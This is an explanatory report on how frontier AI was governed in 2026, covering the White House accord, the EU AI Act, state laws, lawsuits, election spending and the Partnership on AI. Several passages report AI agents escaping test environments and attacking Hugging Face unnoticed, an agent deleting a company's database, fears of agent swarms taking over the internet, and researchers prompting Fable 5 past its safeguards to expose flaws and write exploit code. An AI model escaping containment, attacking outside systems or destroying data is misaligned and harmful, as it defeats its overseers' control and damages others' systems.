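Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord's name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Chief executives, including Elon Musk of xAI, signed for every company except OpenAI, which sent its president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

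Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four commitments. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
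- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

None of the accord's four measures is a promise to delay a model, so in that respect it commits companies to less than even the weakened version of Anthropic's policy. It also has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint an overseer and a committee of about ten people, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported. Some of the measures were already in place or promised.

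AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that the signatories settled for less than they had publicly demanded that same month. It gives most weight to a line in the accord suggesting that the measures might later become law. If they did, the largest companies would have written rules they already met, and smaller rivals would have to pay to catch up. The commentary also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, sees the big labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. Nobody outside the companies can know their motives, but the concern about cost is reasonable, since an outside audit is a much larger burden for a small developer than for Google. The audit is also the most useful measure in the accord, provided the auditor can see enough and is free to publish.

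### What the market rewards

If nobody penalises a company, its behaviour depends on how much it gains from safety and loses through carelessness. Supporters of self-governance expect the market to provide both incentives. Huang expressed this idea when he said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the White House.

Customers have reasons to want some kinds of safety. A business that gives an AI agent access to its records will not want the agent to delete them. One agent deleted a company's entire database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But customers can also punish caution. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The episode shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle,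 and that a large buyer may want fewer limits on a model.

Insurers could in theory do part of a regulator's job. A fire insurer charges less for a building with sprinklers, and a liability insurer could charge less to a developer that tests its models properly. But insurers base such pricing on past claims, and there is no long record of AI disasters to use. Policies also limit payouts, so an insurer has no financial stake in harm above that limit. Insurance seems more likely to improve everyday reliability than to prevent the largest losses.

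Investors seem to want to invest despite plain warnings. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence either way, because companies put every conceivable risk in a prospectus to avoid being sued. OpenAI's behaviour is more informative. Sam Altman said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it evidently did not expect that summer's hacking incidents to deter them.

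Liability has become a more immediate pressure. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. Such suits give a developer a reason to change how its chatbot talks to people in distress, because the harm has an identifiable victim and the company can afford to pay the damages. They give it much less reason to reduce a small risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

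Staff are probably the strongest of these forces, since they can see inside the company and are hard to replace. Jacob Coxon's resignation message drew 153 million views in 36 hours, and within days Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Common Dreams reports that two Anthropic researchers spoke up after Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and Samuel Marks said that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. But executives can ignore their staff. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies also differ in how freely people can speak. Anthropic's policy prohibits contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta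 for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. Although they were among the people best placed to influence the companies from within, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

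Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, a "race to the top", but that this was no longer enough and capabilities had to advance more slowly so that precautions could catch up. The immediate cause of the essay was a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

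Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The state-run China Daily objected that a safety framework without China was hardly global, and Amodei's wish to widen the American lead was explicit in the essay. Agreeing in principle also committed the companies to fairly little. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

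Companies that try to slow down together also face a legal problem. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown in AI development looks like such an agreement. Amodei foresaw this and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

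Six days after the essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that run these services in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they opposed "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability". They did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

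The court would have to decide whether a few public statements of support amount to an agreement, and the suit may well fail on that point. It could still make company lawyers nervous about further talks. The plaintiffs' economic argument has a gap because they assume each company can slow down on its own when safety requires it, while the companies and their staff say competition prevents this. But the plaintiffs are right that nobody would check whether a private pact between the market leaders served the public or only the leaders. A law that bound every developer would avoid both problems.

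Anthropic's competitor-dependent promises are another way round antitrust law, since a company can announce that it will match its rivals' precautions without making an agreement with them. But Anthropic accepts that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions of its promises apply.

The companies can already discuss less contentious matters at the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. It is formally a nonprofit, but frontier developers run and fund it, so in practice it is closer to a trade association than to a charity that oversees them. Anthropic drew on conversations with other companies there when it chose which dangers to include in its 2025 policy. The forum is well suited to problems where every member gains by cooperating, such as agreeing how to test for a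 particular danger, but it has no power to make a member hold back a model.

### Knowledge and speed

The best argument for self-governance is that developers know more about their models than anyone else and can act faster. A developer sees a model months before outsiders do and can restrict or withdraw it without a hearing or a vote. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos system could discover thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, in some runs for less than $50. Anthropic restricted access to the model instead of putting it on general sale. Fortune reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. Although pausing after an accident is a weaker measure than a binding promise to pause before one, a regulator could hardly have arranged the pause faster.

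Companies' own rules have also spread, without legislatures first having to understand the technology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them when they required large developers to publish such documents. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and some other companies now use similar filters.

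This advantage in knowledge has limits, however. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face over several days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face raised the alarm. Governments can also act quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the model's suspension.

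## State regulation and the part nonprofits play in it

The US government's order against Fable 5 used a power that only a state has. A nonprofit with the same concerns could only have published them. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the order, but the company obeyed it.

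The government seems to have known less about the model than the company did. Its letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it reports that the federal testers at CAISI also thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

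The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had also agreed to report malicious activity and to cooperate with the government over future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. During the same weeks OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which it had good reason to treat as an order after a rival had lost its main product.

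Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, so they contain no standard for deciding whether a model is safe. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". The objection is fair, even though it comes from the company subject to the controls. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" because it had also cut off European customers.

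### The EU AI Act

The European Union has a statutory process of the kind Anthropic asked for. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks.

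A Code of Practice fills in the detail. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that 13 independent experts drew it up, and that signing is voluntary but companies that decline lose the legal certainty it gives. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its safety chapter requires companies to report on a model's risks before release and to protect whistleblowers. The chapter also requires independent outside testing, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) noted two exceptions. A developer may skip the testing if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if reasonable efforts fail to find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce.

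The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list, but both must still obey the Act.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

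The Office has used them gently so far. Its preferred first step is a technical compliance dialogue, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to leading developers and covered security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents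 were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

Another part of the Act, covering high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure, has been delayed. Its main duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons: technical standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. A law that leaves detail to standards bodies can therefore be delayed when their work is late. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

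### California and New York

The two main American laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have gone further by passing SB 315, which requires outside audits.

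| | EU AI Act (advanced models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Much as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
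| Enforcer | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, and removal from the market | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company still decides what the framework promises. It may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer therefore breaks no law by dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The law does prohibit a company from ignoring promises that remain in its framework and from making false statements about catastrophic risk.

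With a 30% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty under California's law has an expected cost of $300,000, which is surely less than a frontier developer would lose by holding back a model for a month. The law probably works mostly by exposing companies to embarrassment and giving other people evidence to use. At the same odds, the EU's maximum fine has an expected cost of €360 million for the €40 billion company, enough to affect a decision about release.

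### Government testers

Some public bodies test AI models but do not regulate them. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, since renamed the AI Security Institute and CAISI respectively. Both depend on developers' cooperation, but they can draw on intelligence agencies and classified knowledge that a nonprofit tester lacks. Anthropic gave both governments access to Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. The testing did not prevent the dispute that followed, because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a flaw had to be to justify government action.

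A presidential order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, policy specialist Dave Kasten called the period reasonable but said that models used inside companies were the larger problem. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it, and a review before release would miss anything that went wrong in that month.

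The White House said that it had finalised the scheme on 1 August, but described it only in general terms. Without published rules, outsiders cannot judge how strict a review is. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, recounts how the group requested the rules, the list of participating companies and the legal basis, and sued for them on 1 September under freedom of information law. Nonprofits thus monitor regulators as well as companies.

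### Where regulation falls short

Lawmaking has been slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Expertise is also limited. In November three European nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about test results and the computing power used in training. Virkkunen's remark about the press suggests that their concern is justified.

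Industry money shapes what legislatures do. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying in 2025, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One cited in Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. These companies also lobby on many other subjects, so the figure overstates their spending on AI. Still, 51 large charities would each have to spend the $1 million that the tax formula allows to match it.

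A new president can quickly revoke rules made by executive order. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. A statute is harder to reverse, but legislators can postpone it when preparations run late, as the Digital Omnibus shows.

National borders limit all of these laws. The Commission's list of signatories includes no leading Chinese developer. The EU's control over market access gives it no power over a model still being tested in California, even though the agents that escaped from such tests attacked systems in several countries.

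### Federal preemption

In the United States, companies and states are also fighting over who may regulate AI. Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, argue that a model is the same product in every state, so 50 sets of rules would add cost without adding safety. In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The state's attorney general, who would have to enforce the law, had called it "really problematic".

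In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told senators that it amounted to immunity for large technology companies, because Congress offered nothing in place of the laws it would remove. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had also objected, so the result cannot be credited to nonprofits alone. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration proposed a framework that would preempt them.

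The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, gave safety advocates a harder choice. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and require audits of frontier developers. In return, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how the models are used. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill so far but reported that they were split. Some wanted to start building federal capacity at once. Others feared that the wording would also override child safety laws and stop states from tightening their own rules while Congress did nothing.

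Recent history supports the second group. New York adapted California's law, Illinois added audits, and the federal draft borrowed from California and New York. States have produced most of the American rules on frontier AI by improving on one another's work, and a three-year ban would interrupt that. But no state can pay for a testing institute with access to classified information. The trade would be worthwhile if the federal audits had real force. The June draft did not give them that, though a Trahan aide promised that the final bill would. Democratic leaders opposed the bill before the elections, and Congress had not passed it by December.

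### The case for waiting

A legislature that regulates early has to guess which dangers will matter and how to measure them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised this objection when he vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. The bill applied to models that were expensive to train, however risky or safe their uses, and Newsom thought it could give the public false confidence while smaller models did the harm. Bad rules also tend to survive, because companies build their procedures around them and officials gain a stake in keeping them.

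Early rules also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. When Anthropic tightened its filter to satisfy the government, it began blocking some requests from programmers fixing their own software. These programmers outnumber attackers, and every flaw they fail to fix helps an attacker. The Trump administration also argues that large-scale regulation would give China an advantage. That argument is weaker against disclosure rules, which slow a company down very little, than against a ban on release.

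Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to the power itself. He thinks the June order prepares the way for a licensing system, in which nobody may release a model without the state's permission, and called the secrecy around it "egregious". An administration could use such a power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic had been fighting the same administration over military use of its models only months before the Fable 5 order. The company called the order a misunderstanding and did not allege retaliation, but because the standard was unpublished, nobody could have proved whether the order was retaliatory.

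These objections are strong against licences and fixed technical limits, but much weaker against duties to publish safety plans, report accidents and protect staff who speak up, because these duties cost little and provide the information needed to write later rules. Waiting also has a drawback, since a company is harder to regulate once it has raised money and signed contracts on the assumption that it won't be.

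### A bill from draft to signature

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing the idea, helping draft the text and organising support, while a legislator introduces the bill as its author. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 with three nonprofit sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California, and Encode, a youth-led group. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to yearly audits. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

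Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a nonprofit research institute. Anthropic has since hired him as its chief global affairs officer. The appointment illustrates how easily the few people who know this field move between nonprofits, companies and government, though it does not show that the advice was biased.

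Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, with Encode, Economic Security Action California and a newer nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. The early text dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the experts had reported, Wiener added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. A requirement for outside audits from 2030 was added in the summer but removed before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

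The sponsors won a law by giving up most of the requirements that SB 1047 would have placed on companies. New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines to a tenth before signing it that December. Nonprofits can evidently get a bill as far as the governor, but its final terms depend on the governor, whom companies can also lobby.

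### Advising and watching in Brussels

European nonprofits more often work through official roles. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice included people from nonprofit research centres, such as Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. These experts had to balance the demands of companies, academics and campaigners, and the exceptions to outside testing are one result. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which has no power to make decisions, elected two co-chairs, one for commercial interests and one for everyone else. The second was Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights nonprofit.

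The AI Office's complaint tool may prove more useful. Any person or organisation can report a suspected breach, and employees have a separate confidential channel. If a nonprofit tests a model and finds something the company has not disclosed, it can report this to the Office, which has the power to fine, though the result depends on whether the Office has the staff to follow up.

### Money in the 2026 elections

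Two networks with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and faster development, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Public First Action, founded in response, has ties to three super PACs, one Republican, one Democratic and one bipartisan.

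| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $140 million | $80 million by June 2026, according to its organisers |
| Prominent donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million |
| Spent on primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Spent on the general election by late October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
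| Largest single contest | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Spending was more even than fundraising. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but by late October it had spent less than a quarter of that amount on the general election. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift for election advertisements. The company had given nothing more by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

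Bores, a member of the New York Assembly and the main author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. The attack was probably meant as much to warn other legislators as to keep him out of Congress. Bores lost the June primary, but Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. Calvin is not neutral, since Encode campaigns for such laws, but if he is right, the industry's money made Bores better known. The other side spent over $13 million on Bores and still lost. Fortune (2026) concluded at the time that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 contests.

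These results are hard to interpret as a verdict on AI policy. Many of the advertisements were about immigration or the cost of living and did not mention AI. Both networks supported the Republican Kevin Hern, so at least one of them must have been buying goodwill. Democrats won both houses in November, and voter surveys suggest that concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Any strong AI law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The safest conclusion is that a well-funded nonprofit network can respond to industry spending with spending of its own, which is useful to a legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act.

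### Asking a court to stop

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court for an immediate order forbidding the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*), a restriction no legislature had imposed.

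The case rests on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair business practices. The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, interfering with other people's computers and defying the state's policy of developing frontier AI safely. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes executives on the chance of disaster and cites a securities filing from two days earlier in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The complaint also relies on a California rule that bars developers from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own.

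To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported. This argument has a fair chance, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. The request for a freeze is much more ambitious, because a judge would have to decide what counts as a more capable model and then supervise five companies' research. The defendants can also point out that California's legislature considered how to regulate frontier AI and chose to require disclosure.

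If the groups did win, the order would apply to all five companies, so none of the five would have to slow down alone. It would not bind Chinese developers or American ones outside the case. Even a losing case could be useful if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents about what the companies knew.

State attorneys general are pursuing related claims with more authority. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want limits on models that improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A court is likely to give more weight to a state's claim to speak for the public than to the same claim from four charities. But the nonprofits were free to ask for more than any of those states had, and to sue all five companies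 at once.

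## The Partnership on AI and agreed good practice

The Partnership on AI looks for measures that companies will accept and involves them in writing those measures, whereas the groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 asked for a freeze that none was likely to agree to. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership, and Apple joined soon afterwards. By mid-2026 it had 142 partners, according to the Partnership's *Our Partners*.

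### Who joins and who decides

Any company or nonprofit can apply to join the Partnership on AI, but the board must approve each application. Companies that join make a yearly contribution. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* describes several protections against company control. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. Directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide a project's recommendations, so a company on the board is not supposed to strike out advice that would cost it money. The companies' main gifts fund general running costs, and donors cannot reserve them for a particular project.

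These rules protect a project's conclusions better than they protect the choice of projects, because directors who approve the research plan can keep a subject off it. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A congressional subcommittee had just called Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google monopolies, and all four had seats on the Partnership's early board. That does not prove anyone blocked the subject, since a small organisation with two years of project work was bound to have gaps.

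### From disagreement to a text

Standing committees bring partners together to discuss a subject, such as AI in the media. Staff then work with a smaller group on a draft, collect comments and publish the result. In February 2023 this process produced a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video generated or altered, usually with AI.

Drafting took a year. The media committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and more than 50 organisations took part, including start-ups, social media platforms, broadcasters and human rights groups. WITNESS, one of the participants, wrote in *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) that it had been involved from the start so that the text would reflect threats that communities at risk had identified. The Partnership's staff had the main say over the wording.

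The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* contains 20 practices for those who build the tools and those who create or distribute the media. It mainly calls for disclosure, which can be direct, such as a label that viewers see, or indirect, such as a record of an image's origin hidden in the file.

Much of the disagreement seems to have ended up in the text as qualifications and exceptions. Toolmakers should make altered media as easy to detect as possible, but "without stifling innovation in photorealism". Creators should explain how they got consent from the people they depict, except for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive purposes. A satirist, a human rights group and an image-generator company can all accept this wording, partly because each can read it differently.

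Organisations that formally support the framework agreed to join a group that compares experiences, attend one or two meetings in 2023 and submit a case study every year. The Partnership does not audit or certify them. It likens the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, but this overstates the framework's force because courts can usually enforce a constitution. Partners that do not sign up to a particular framework have even fewer duties. For them, adopting recommendations is one of several ways to take part, along with attending meetings and sitting on committees.

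### What the supporters did

Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a technology nonprofit that also signed up. The framework eventually had 18 supporters, made up of 11 companies, two public broadcasters and five nonprofit or academic groups. Ten of them submitted case studies in March 2024, five in November 2024 and the last three in 2025. The Partnership lists one case from each supporter, although supporters were originally required to provide one a year.

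Most of the companies described a decision about a product. OpenAI wrote about building disclosure into every image from its DALL-E generator, TikTok about new rules for labelling AI-made content, and Bumble about keeping AI-generated profiles off its dating app. Meta changed its labels after hearing from users. The two broadcasters made opposite choices about using AI to hide someone's identity, both of which the framework allows. The BBC used face-swapping to disguise people it had interviewed, while Canada's CBC considered using AI to conceal a news source and decided against it.

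These cases are reasonable evidence that the companies took the steps they describe, since anyone who uses the products can see many of the labels, but weak evidence that the framework was the reason. Each company wrote its own account, and Adobe would have had to decide how to label the output of its Firefly image generator even without the framework. The questions were also fairly undemanding. The Partnership on AI's template, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), required supporters to explain their objectives but let them choose whether to mention any internal or external tensions.

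The nonprofits' cases were more critical. WITNESS, in a case study for the Partnership on AI, examined a social media account that used AI to imagine how children who disappeared under Argentina's military junta might look today. The account had a worthy purpose but did not clearly tell viewers that the images were synthetic. Researchers at Stanford found that labels do little about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This shows a limit of the framework's main remedy, since labels help when the harm comes from deceiving the viewer, and most of the harm from these images does not.

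In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Partnership staff Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew on all 18 cases to make new recommendations, though they cautioned that their sample was limited. They advised platforms to explain how an image was made or edited instead of only marking it as AI-generated, and to agree on common symbols. They also wanted toolmakers to check their training data for child abuse material. After two years of voluntary practice, they asked governments to consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections, one of its most dangerous uses.

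### Advice for developers of foundation models

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) deals more directly with frontier developers. It contains 22 guidelines for foundation models, which are models that other people can build products on. A developer selects its type of model and type of release to see which guidelines apply. All 22 apply to a frontier model that the developer keeps under its own control and offers through a restricted service. For frontier models, the Partnership recommends releasing in stages and limiting access until the safeguards have proved adequate.

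People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and IBM sat in the working group with researchers from nonprofits. The guidance states that it does not represent the views of the participants or their employers, so companies did not commit themselves to anything by sending staff. Most guidelines have a baseline, which is the suggested minimum, and a recommended level above it. For frontier models released for research, the baseline includes publishing details of safety tests, except for findings that would be dangerous to share. Outside audits are only recommended. This was presumably as far as the group could agree, though the guidance also notes that nobody had yet worked out how to do such audits well.

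The synthetic media framework at least had named supporters who had to submit a report to the Partnership. The foundation model guidance has statements of support from individuals. One of them, Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called the guidance a critical contribution but said that "we urgently need updated regulation" of the harms that automated systems already cause.

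### Checking what developers published

The Partnership later began to measure what developers do. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya looked for evidence that 12 American and European developers were documenting the effects of their models after release. They listed 18 activities with help from companies, academics and campaign groups, and rated 17 of them by how many developers had adopted each by November 2024.

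| Adoption | Developers doing it | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; tracking watermarks or other identifiers; systematically reporting incidents to a third party |
| Low | 1 to 3, or only in part | Eight activities, including publishing usage statistics, environmental effects and summaries of incidents |
| Medium | 4 to 6 | Giving outside researchers access; monitoring for incidents; monitoring for breaches of policy; summarising user feedback |
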